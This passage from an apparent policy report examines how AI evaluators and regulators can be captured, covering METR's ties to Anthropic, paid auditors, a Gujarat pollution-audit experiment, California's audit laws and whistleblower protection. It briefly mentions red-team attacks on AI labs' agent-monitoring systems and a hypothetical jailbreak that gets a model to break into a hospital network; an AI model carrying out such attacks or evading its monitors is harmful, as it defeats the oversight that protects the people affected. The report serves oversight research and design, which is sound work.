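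METR's headline estimate, that Anthropic is improving twice as fast, is weaker evidence of METR's independence than its criticism that the company's own report played the matter down. The estimate supports Amodei's case for a slowdown and may also impress investors, so a friendly evaluator might have been happy to publish it. Such an evaluator would have been less keen to publish the criticism.

### Is METR independent?

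Clubic reports that David Sacks and other critics consider METR too close to Anthropic because both have links to the movement concerned with the dangers of AI. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) makes the same criticism in much more detail and argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants.

| Alleged tie | What supports it | Kind of dependence |
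|---|---|---|
| METR's staff have friends at AI companies | METR has disclosed "strong social ties" and works from a shared research centre that hosts some of the companies' staff | Social |
| METR takes tokens, which are units of model use that AI companies sell | METR confirms this | Financial and access |
| Investors in Anthropic fund METR | The investors are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker. It funded the organisation from which METR split off in 2023, and a RAND programme that later gave METR $10 million | Financial, but indirect |
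| Holden Karnofsky links the two organisations | He used to run Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR thanked him in some early work | Social, but indirect |
| Former Coefficient staff hold senior posts at METR | Gyges reports several | Social |
| Anthropic can end METR's access | The arrangement is voluntary | Access |

METR has a rule against accepting payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It relies on donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and METR's *Updates* record that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. With that much money, it does not need Anthropic's business. METR says on its home page that it uses the companies' tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. In the November study, it used them mostly to analyse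 data.

Gyges argues that tokens are as good as cash, since Anthropic sells them. They are valuable, but METR could buy ordinary tokens with its donations. It could not buy time with an unreleased model, so the gift matters more as access than as money.

The link through Coefficient is real but weaker than it sounds. Gyges acknowledges that METR seems to have mostly cut its tie to the grant-maker, and cannot prove that anyone intended the RAND money to reach METR. Even if someone did, a donor with shares in Anthropic would influence an assessment only if METR knew what the donor wanted and hoped for more money. There is no evidence of such an understanding. METR could make the suspicion easier to assess by publishing how much of its income comes, directly or indirectly, from people with a stake in a company it evaluates.

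The social ties are harder to dismiss, because METR has disclosed them and a rule on payments would not address them. But the critics disagree about how such ties would bias an evaluator. Sacks has accused Anthropic of exaggerating danger to obtain favourable regulation, so he would expect a friendly evaluator to find too much risk, while Gyges fears that one would find too little. An evaluator who shares Anthropic's outlook could make both errors, by being alarmed about AI in general and overly trusting of Anthropic in particular.

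Some of METR's work suggests that it is not lenient. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Coefficient before joining METR, wrote in November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. However, METR (2025) judged an earlier set of redactions to be justified on balance, a judgment that may well have been correct but that nobody outside could check.

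None of these criticisms prevented Anthropic from releasing a model, so they do not show how METR would behave if its criticism might do so, which is when its dependence on access would matter most. METR's influence comes largely from seeing what others cannot, and Anthropic could decline to renew the arrangement without giving a reason. METR's managers could have this in mind even if nobody at Anthropic threatened it.

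Critics also doubt that the team is large enough. The security consultant Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because reading everything an employee can see would take up most of their time. He would prefer to treat the arrangement as a pilot. METR has about 35 employees, so it would need to hire many more people to staff similar teams at several companies. It has previously said that it did not intend to claim the role of an auditor.

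### Rotation and mixed teams

If six evaluators each stayed for 18 months and started three months apart, one would leave every three months and the other five would keep the team's knowledge. Eighteen months is short compared with a nuclear inspector's seven years, but AI changes so quickly that much of what an evaluator learns will be out of date by then. The main obstacle is that companies worry evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Evaluators who moved from one company to another would need a gap in between, perhaps spent on work that involves neither.

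Rotating individuals does little to counter an outlook that the whole organisation shares. A METR evaluator's replacement may work from the same research centre and have the same friends. The bank study suggests rotating organisations instead, for example by alternating between METR and a government institute. Alternating can reveal a difference in strictness fairly soon when there are thousands of banks, but it could take a decade with one developer that publishes a risk report every six months.

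A faster method would be for two organisations to review the same report separately and commit to their conclusions before seeing each other's. If they disagreed about whether a threshold had been crossed, readers would learn that the judgement was difficult and know what to ask about. This would roughly double the cost, and Anthropic would have to trust another group with its secrets.

Mixed teams combine people from different organisations from the start. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring together. They had different employers but perhaps similar outlooks. Somebody who has investigated bank fraud or inspected reactors would know much less about AI but might be quicker to ask why a manager changed a sentence. Accenture, the consultancy whose AI business is also due to place evaluators at Anthropic,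 probably has fewer social ties to the company than METR does, but Anthropic pays it. Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Members of a mixed team may still defer to whoever knows most about the technology. Beim found that the New York Fed's search for agreement weakened its warnings, which suggests having each member write down a conclusion before the team discusses it, and keeping those notes.

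### A right to stay and a judge of redactions

A guaranteed right of access would address the dependence that METR can do least about. The nuclear rule is a good model because an operator that dislikes an inspector's findings cannot shut the inspector out. Congress could give evaluators the same right at frontier developers. Until it does, a contract could fix the evaluator's term at, say, two years, and require the company to publish its reasons and pay a large sum if it ends the contract early. The evaluator would need duties in return, since a company should be able to remove an evaluator who leaks its secrets.

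A right of access protects the evaluating organisation more than the individual evaluator. The Fed had the power to dismiss Segarra, though Goldman Sachs did not. An embedded evaluator could face the same problem if their managers want to stay on good terms with a developer, even if the organisation's access is secure.

Someone outside both METR and the firm needs to judge redactions. METR can tell the public that a redaction is excessive but cannot show why, so readers see a disagreement over text that only the two parties have read. In American freedom-of-information cases, judges can read withheld documents in private, and agencies usually have to list what they withheld and explain why. METR's table of missing evidence resembles such a list, but nobody with the power to restore the missing material examines it.

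An outside judge could ask whether a passage would help a competitor or an attacker, and whether readers could assess the risk without it. The judge would normally keep details of a training method secret, but would release Anthropic's private admission that its acceleration might exceed a factor of two, because a rival can do very little with that information. In less clear cases, the judge could order a summary, such as a range instead of an exact figure.

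The judge would have to understand the technology, and many people who understand it have worked for a developer or hope to. A small panel of a retired judge and technical experts from universities could reduce this problem, if the company did not choose its members. Rulings would also take time. METR published its assessment a week after its fieldwork ended, and waiting two months for a ruling would have made it much less useful. It would be better to publish the redacted version immediately and restore passages later if the panel ordered it.

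## Who chooses and pays the auditor or regulator

Auditors in most industries depend on fees from the firms they check. The firm usually picks the auditor, agrees a price and decides whether to rehire it the next year. Several plans for auditing AI developers would copy this arrangement. METR, by contrast, takes no fee from Anthropic.

### How a hired auditor becomes lenient

An honest auditor can end up favouring a client without any bargain between them. Suppose ten auditors could review a developer's safety report, and eight would sincerely conclude that the model needs more safeguards while two would pass it. A developer that asks around before hiring can choose one of the two. The public will then learn almost nothing from the audit, even though the auditor's opinion is sincere.

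Over time, lenient auditors win more work, which gives the others a reason to become more lenient too. An auditor who earns $1 million a year from a client and hopes to keep that client for five more years could lose $5 million by writing a harsh report, and the client doesn't need to mention this. In the bargaining model described earlier, a firm wastes part of what it spends on an official because it has to disguise the favour. An audit fee is legal, so the firm can pay it openly and waste almost nothing, which means λ is close to zero.

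Credit ratings provide some evidence that who pays a rater affects its judgment. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

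After Enron collapsed, Congress created a non-profit board to oversee company auditors and limited the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it did not. American companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

### The Gujarat experiment

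The best evidence on how to change these incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution.

The system had many formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an average audit, while a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

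Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left 240 in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
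| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of them |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors, and 40,000 or 35,000 for the rest |

The colleges visited the plants unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. They were certified only for a more polluting class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants in the old system, without warning the auditors there.

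These visits showed how false the ordinary reports were. Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56% of readings at plants under the old system within the legal limit. The auditors had reported 85%, which means they falsely reported about 29% of all readings as legal. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors placed 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Auditors seem to have chosen figures that were legal but not good enough to attract attention.

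In the new system, the share of false passes fell by about 80%, to around 5% of readings. About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants in the old one, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board, which punished the worst violations most severely. In the year before the study, the board had cut off the electricity or water of about a tenth of the plants.

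Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010. These firms reported more truthfully when the central pool paid them and somebody checked their work, so it is hard to attribute the improvement simply to the new system attracting more honest people. The higher fee alone does not explain it either. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, on average, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher.

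The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed, although other evidence suggested that the accuracy bonus helped. False reporting also continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of soot and dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

### What would carry over to AI

The practice of paying auditors from a central pool would be easy to copy in AI. If six developers paid into a fund and a public body hired the auditors, no developer could reward a lenient auditor with more work.

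Random assignment is harder for AI. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, whereas perhaps a handful of organisations could examine a frontier developer thoroughly, and some of their staff used to work for such a developer. A lottery is pointless if there are only three candidates and two have conflicts of interest. But most of the benefit in Gujarat probably came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors, and a public body could do the same for AI by assigning auditors on a fixed rotation.

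A small market also makes each client more valuable to the auditor. A Gujarat audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, so a full team that lost one plant lost a fifteenth of its work. An AI auditor with four clients would lose a quarter of its work if one left. This is an argument for paying AI auditors through multi-year contracts that developers cannot cancel.

Repeat checks could work better for AI than for air pollution in one respect. A developer can store the exact version of a model that an auditor tested, whereas the smoke an auditor measured is gone by the time a second team arrives. The second team could then repeat a fifth of the AI tests, chosen at random after the auditor had submitted its results. The method is less useful for judgements such as whether a company's managers take risk seriously, because there is no correct answer to compare them with.

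The accuracy bonus would need a different formula for tests of AI models. In Gujarat, auditors earned less the further their readings were from the colleges' readings. But when two teams test whether a model can break into a computer network, the team that tries harder usually gets the higher score, so the Gujarat formula would cut a careful auditor's pay if the second team was lazy. It would be fairer to penalise auditors only for dangers that they missed and the second team found.

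The plants in Gujarat also faced much worse consequences from an unfavorable audit than AI developers do. A plant risked closure if it failed to submit an audit, and a fine or worse if the audit was unfavorable. An accurate report on an AI model will change little if nobody with legal power has to read it.

### Rules for independent AI auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the most detailed plan so far for this new profession. They want auditors to verify developers' claims about safety and security using non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance for these audits. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

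To protect auditors' independence, they propose:

- compulsory disclosure of financial relationships
- standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor
- cooling-off periods for people moving from developers to auditors, and for people moving the other way
- urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit
- an accreditation programme, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that Congress created after Enron

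Requiring auditors to disclose any shares they hold in a developer would help readers decide how far to trust a report, but it would not remove the auditor's incentive to favor the developer. Banning such holdings would remove it, as it would for officials. The ban should cover options as well as shares, whether held by the auditor or the auditor's spouse.

Several people who wrote the plan work for organisations that already test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and more audits would mean more work for them. That is a reason to examine their case for audits carefully, but less of a reason to distrust their independence rules, which would mostly restrict auditors.

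Money is only one way for a developer to influence an auditor. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over the design of an evaluation from control over the resources it needs, such as computing power, funding and access to the model. The paper examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI institutes. In one exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Britain and Singapore led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself.

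Evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources were at most partly independent. This result follows partly from how Adan and colleagues define independence, which includes being able to run and repeat the tests, but the distinction is still useful. They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource, but free computing credits from a provider as only partly its own, because the provider can withdraw them. By the same reasoning, a central pool would free an AI auditor from relying on the developer's money, but the auditor would still rely on the developer for access to the unreleased model. Gujarat's auditors depended less on the plants' cooperation because the law required the plants to have an audit.

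### California's audit laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. From 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to join a public register.

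| Question | Answer under the two laws |
|---|---|
| Who accredits the auditor? | The state agency, which can also suspend or end the designation |
| Who selects the auditor? | The developer, which does not have to have an audit at all |
| Who pays? | The developer may pay, at reasonable market rates that do not depend on the result |
| Who sees the result? | The developer, and neither law requires anyone to publish it |

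Designated organisations also have to report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but not on what they found at each company.

The ban on paying by result is sensible, but it does not stop a developer from hiring an auditor it expects to be lenient or dropping a strict one later. Gujarat's old system was stricter in some ways, because audits were compulsory, the board received them and plants had to change audit firms periodically. Auditors still filed false reports on a large scale.

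California's laws may encourage developers to look for lenient auditors. Under SB 813, if someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, an audit performed to the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer therefore benefits from a favourable report, and a critical one could help the person suing.

AB 1405 has some useful rules on conflicts of interest. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not check its own work or assign anyone who, while employed by the developer in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors may not seek a job with the developer during an audit, but they can accept one the day after it ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months.

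The rule on shares also became more flexible. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the 2025 version barred auditors from auditing companies in which they had a financial interest, with an exception. The final law prohibits only interests that "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence or objectivity. A small holding might pass that test, but someone will have to decide what counts as small enough.

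Until late August, SB 813 would have created a state commission on AI safety and had the state develop minimum standards. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the amendments that removed both provisions and made clear that audits were voluntary, but it still considered the bill premature. AI safety groups had supported the earlier version and technology trade associations had opposed it, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. As with New York's RAISE Act, the final text moved toward the industry's position, but this alone does not prove that lobbying caused the change.

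The laws could still do some good. A public register would make it easier for the state to exclude auditors who mislead it, and a future legislature that wanted compulsory audits would already have accredited people to carry them out.

The federal government's AI Accord, a voluntary agreement with developers, also lets them hire their own auditors. Its signatories, which include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company could improve on this by publishing the names of the auditors it considered and the reasons for its choice.

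### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. Brokerage firms pay for FINRA, and the SEC supervises it.

Under his plan, the AI industry would probably provide most of the money. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and developers would voluntarily submit these for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Startups and universities whose models fell below the threshold would be exempt.

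The argument for industry funding is that testing frontier models requires expensive staff and computing power. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, adds that the plan had a realistic chance of winning over an administration that opposed licensing and did not want to spend taxpayers' money on it. David Sacks, who later accused the leading developers of wanting a cartel, preferred the plan to direct government regulation. A body that published its tests would also improve on the secret framework that officials have used since August.

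FINRA's own record is mixed. Kahn reports whistleblowers' complaints that it did little about problem brokers at large firms. Brad Bennett, whose criticism carries particular weight because he used to run enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms on securities litigation, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but it used public information that others can check.

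FINRA also has two advantages that a body for AI might lack. First, it oversees more than 3,000 firms, so few of them matter much to its budget. If five AI developers split the cost of a standards body equally, each would provide a fifth of its income, and any of them could leave while the scheme was voluntary. Second, FINRA rests on federal law. It can write its own rules, but the SEC has to approve them, as law professor Andrew Tuch points out in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026).

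Hassabis wants the first tests to be "developed in consultation with Frontier Labs", which is understandable because the developers know most about what their models can do. But a developer that helps write a test also learns how to pass it. Hassabis recognises this danger and says the body should eventually create its own secret tests. A founding law could set a deadline for this, such as one year after the body opens.

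Who sits on the board matters as much. Hassabis does not say how many seats each group would have or who would fill them. On FINRA's board, members from outside the industry outnumber those from within it. An AI body would need the same rule, and someone other than the developers would need to appoint the outside members, because developers could otherwise fill those seats with allies.

Other critics object that the system would start out voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, told Kahn that he understood the practical argument for this but wanted a clear plan for making the system compulsory. Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that would have the power to block a release from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) accepts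 a narrow role for self-regulation but rejects it as a substitute for public oversight.

By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That oversight was what had made FINRA a reasonable model for the plan. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, so they may have settled for what they could get. But such a body could not compel another developer to submit a model, and it could not easily punish one of its founders.

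Aidan Gomez, the head of the smaller developer Cohere, accused the leading companies of forming a cartel. In a blog post quoted in Taha's *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*, he wrote that the dispute was about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Gomez isn't neutral either, since Cohere competes with these companies. But his concern is reasonable, because Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers. Such an agreement between competitors could break competition law unless the government authorises it.

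In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop the administration's version of the idea, in which the SEC would have supervised the new body. In September he told Congress that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. The two positions are compatible if he was objecting to a body that answers only to its founders.

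### Taxes and compulsory levies

A government can avoid depending on developers' money by funding oversight with taxes. Britain and the United States both fund their AI institutes this way, but neither institute has the legal power to stop a release. The table compares them with three bodies that the industry funds or would fund.

| Body | Who pays | Can a firm withhold the money? | Power over the firm |
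|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers, around £66 million a year in 2025 | No | None, and developers grant access voluntarily |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Taxpayers, with up to $10 million set aside in 2024 | No | None of its own, although the Commerce Department can impose export controls |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly AI developers | Yes, unless a law makes payment compulsory | None at first, later the power to keep a model off the US market |
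| FINRA | Brokerage firms | Not if they want to stay in business | Can fine firms and expel them |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Mostly nuclear operators | No | Can shut a reactor down |

The British institute's larger budget lets it employ its own experts, so it relies less on what developers say. But a developer that disliked its findings could refuse it access to the next model. The American institute had much less money and less protection from politics. Kahn reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. A tax-funded evaluator does not have to please a developer, but it may have to please a minister, whom the developer can lobby.

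A compulsory levy would fund a regulator with the industry's money without requiring the industry's consent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has a budget of roughly $900 million a year and by law recovers most of it in fees from the operators and others it regulates. An operator cannot cut its fees in response to a harsh inspection report. If AI developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1% levy on that revenue would raise $100 million a year, somewhat more than the British institute's budget. The money could also pay for the central pool of auditors.

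A levy does not protect a regulator if the industry can renegotiate it. American drug companies pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines, but Congress must renew the programme every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry, including how quickly it reviews applications. The fees have paid for more reviewers, and patients benefit when good drugs arrive sooner. But the negotiations give companies regular chances to influence the agency's priorities. A permanent levy with a formula fixed in law would give them fewer chances.

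There are so few AI developers that a regulator funded by levies on them might lose a large share of its income if it stopped one from selling its models. If six companies paid equal levies, the loss could be a sixth. A reserve equal to a year's spending, or a government promise to cover the gap, would keep the regulator's budget from depending on every developer staying in business.

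## Published reasons, whistleblowers and outside challenge

Even if a secure budget prevents a developer from cutting off its regulator's funding, the developer can still call the regulator's director. To find out whether a call changed a decision, somebody needs a record of what the director knew and whom they spoke to. That person or body also needs the power to act on the record.

Suppose a federal office has to approve every frontier model before release, and a developer called Calder submits a model on 2 March. By 20 March the office's testers have found a jailbreak that gets the model to break into a copy of a hospital's network in six attempts out of ten, and they advise a 60-day delay. On 22 March Calder's head of policy, who used to be deputy to the office's director, phones the director twice. The director approves the release the next day.

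| Safeguard | What it would reveal | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Log of contacts with the firm | Two calls from a former deputy on the eve of the approval | Reporters, Congress, an inspector general |
| Written reasons | What evidence the director relied on, and how the director dealt with the jailbreak | A court, or a reviewer with security clearance |
| Record of overruled advice | That the testers wanted 60 more days | Congress, an inspector general |
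| Protected disclosure | A third call that nobody logged, or an order to rewrite the testers' memo | An inspector general, Congress |
| Right to contest | Any gap between the reasons and the evidence, once the office has to defend them | A hospital association, for example |

None of these records would prove much alone. The calls might have been about paperwork, and testers can be too cautious. But suppose the written reasons are that Calder delivered a new safeguard on 22 March and that the testers then got the attack to work only once in 200 attempts. The director would then have a good answer, and the calls would have an innocent explanation. If the only written reason is "the balance of benefits", an inspector general should ask what the director learned on the calls.

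### Logs and dissents in use

Such records let outsiders see at once that the Food and Drug Administration had overruled expert advice when it approved Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, in June 2021. In November 2020, none of the agency's eleven outside advisers would accept the company's one successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. The agency had also published a review in which its own statistician disagreed with colleagues who favoured the drug. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

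They knew much less about the agency's dealings with Biogen. In 2022 staff of two House committees reported at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in one year, and found that the agency had not properly documented all its contacts. The agency said such close work with a company was normal for a serious disease with few treatments, and it was partly right. A complete log would have let people judge the relationship before the approval rather than eighteen months after it.

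In many Federal Communications Commission proceedings, anyone who argues a case in a private meeting has to write and file a public summary, usually within two business days. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, employees who disagree with a decision can file a formal objection, and managers have to respond to it.

Rules that require an office to publish staff advice and log conversations have drawbacks. Staff who expect publication may write to protect themselves, and a director may avoid asking for frank advice. An office could reduce this problem by recording only the final recommendation and its main grounds, not every draft. People can also hide a conversation by using a private phone, which is a reason to protect whistleblowers as well as keep a log.

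### What a cleared reviewer would see

Most of the Calder file, including the dates, the names of the callers, the recommended delay and the general kind of danger, could be public without helping an attacker break into a hospital. The wording of the jailbreak, the test questions and Calder's training methods should stay secret.

A reviewer with security clearance, whom neither Calder nor the director had chosen, could read the secret part. The reviewer would publicly answer a few fixed questions: whether the evidence supported the reasons, whether anything new arrived after the testers gave their advice, and whether the log matched the telephone records. If the answers showed a problem, the reviewer could send the decision back to the office, and the model would stay off the market in the meantime.

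Britain already uses something similar in national security cases, where security-cleared lawyers called special advocates examine secret evidence on behalf of people who are not allowed to see it. Once the advocates have seen the evidence, they generally need permission to discuss the case with those people. A reviewer of AI releases would have the same difficulty, because the hospital association might know enough to ask the right question but not realize, without seeing the file, that it needed asking. The association should be able to submit questions before the reviewer opens the file.

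Calder's competitors could also use a right to contest to delay its launch for months. Limiting the challenge to the reviewer's questions, and setting a deadline of perhaps ten days, would leave them little to gain.

### Courts and inspectors general

American courts can set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary if the reasons it gave at the time do not support it. This does not require them to recognise capture, which Carpenter doubts they can do. In the Calder case, a judge could reject "the balance of benefits" as a reason without deciding whether the director was doing a former deputy a favour.

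This protection has large gaps. People who sue have to show a concrete injury, which is hard before anyone has misused the model. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. If a regulator had the power to block models but no duty to do so, probably nobody could sue it for failing to block one. Congress also exempted export controls, which the government used against Anthropic, from the ordinary statute on judicial review, although constitutional claims remain possible.

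Inspectors general can investigate before an injury occurs. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse has proposed that they assess agencies for capture. In ProMarket, Carpenter calls this a good start and suggests an executive order with clear criteria, since officials tend to respond when someone reviews their decisions against a known standard. But presidents can dismiss inspectors general, and President Trump removed about 17 in January 2025. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice, but did not reinstate them.

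### A third seat at the table

In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose bringing in outsiders before the decision. They argue that regulators and firms cooperate best when the same people deal with each other repeatedly and have wide discretion, but that these conditions also make capture easier. Rotating staff and narrowing discretion therefore reduce both capture and cooperation.

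Their solution is to give a public-interest group three powers: access to all the information the regulator has, a place in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. The group might be a trade union in factory safety or an environmental group in pollution control. In the simplest version, the government picks one group for each field, and groups compete to be chosen.

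Their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) models the relationship as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by exploiting the other but both do badly if both try. The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each cell is the firm's gain and the second is the rest of the public's.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
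| Firm cheats | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

An uncaptured regulator cares only about the public's gain. A captured one gives weight α to the firm's gain and 1 − α to the public's. If the firm cheats, the regulator values being flexible at 5α and being strict at 2, so it stops punishing cheats once α exceeds 0.4. If the firm cooperates, the regulator values being strict at 5(1 − α) and being flexible at 4, so it stops being strict with cooperative firms once α exceeds 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.4, it is flexible with cooperative firms and still punishes cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture. It is closer to ordinary fairness, and it falls outside this report's definition of regulatory capture because it does not work against the public.

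The group deters the harmful kind of capture by making it more expensive. In the example, a firm that cheats gains 3 by escaping punishment, so it is worth winning over the regulator if that costs 1. If three groups can also prosecute and each costs 1 to win over, the total is 4 and the firm does better to leave them all alone. A firm that buys a group's leaders also risks the members replacing them or founding a new group. Some activists cannot be bought, and one of them is enough to waste everything the firm spent on the others.

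The scheme fails if the group wants to be strict with every firm. In the table, strictness is better for the public whatever the firm does, so a group that cannot tell whether a firm is cheating will always prefer it. A campaign group may also lose donations if it looks conciliatory. Ayres and Braithwaite think groups are this strict largely because they are excluded, and that groups with information and a place in negotiations will care more about results than about looking tough. This is plausible, but groups that raise money by fighting firms would still have some reason to be strict.

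Ayres and Braithwaite cite mixed evidence on involving workers in enforcement. John Scholz studied 34 American states and found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and bad enforcement may have caused the complaints. Joseph Rees studied joint safety committees of workers and managers, which usually agreed on practical repairs quickly. When they disagreed, managers sometimes announced what the rules required and the workers accepted it. Worker representatives may therefore be too weak more often than they are too zealous. Ayres and Braithwaite describe their own case as purely theoretical, and a critique, *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, argues that they underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence.

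Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal would be difficult to apply to frontier AI. They want every member of the campaign group to have the regulator's information, because informed members can catch leaders who sell out. But it would be unsafe to send a working jailbreak to 10,000 members. One or two cleared representatives could see it instead, but the other members would then have to take their word for it. The public log and published reasons would have to make up for some of the members' lost ability to check.

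### What South Africa's whistleblowers did and what it cost them

All these safeguards assume that the file is accurate and complete. When officials falsify it or keep important conversations out of it, an insider has to report what they did. Mondaq's *Effective Whistleblower Protection* cites a study of fraud in 133 countries in which tips exposed 42% of cases, nearly three times as many as internal audits did. The study covers only detected fraud, but it suggests that internal audits are a poor substitute for tips from colleagues.

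"Whistle-blowers helped to stop state capture," Zondo said in a speech reported in TimesLIVE's *Pay whistle-blowers, says Zondo, as R2.5bn is recovered in state capture probes* (2023). The two people who leaked the Gupta emails, which helped push Parliament into action in 2017, left South Africa before journalists published them. Athol Williams, a former partner at Bain, gave the commission evidence about the firm's work at the revenue service and fled the country in 2021 because he feared for his life. Martha Ngoye, head of legal services at the state passenger railway, Prasa, testified about its corrupt contracts and lost her job. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Zondo* (2022), the state companies Prasa and South African Airways themselves caused some of the harm to their whistleblowers.

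Others were killed. Babita Deokaran, a senior official in Gauteng province's health department, questioned suspicious payments to suppliers of Tembisa Hospital. Gunmen shot her outside her home in August 2021. Six men went to prison for the murder, but *See what happens when your Mphuthis and Hasanes blow the whistle?* (Meth, 2026) points out that the question of who ordered it remains unresolved. In December 2025 gunmen killed Marius van der Merwe, weeks after he testified to the Madlanga commission as Witness D.

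### Zondo's recommendations and the draft law

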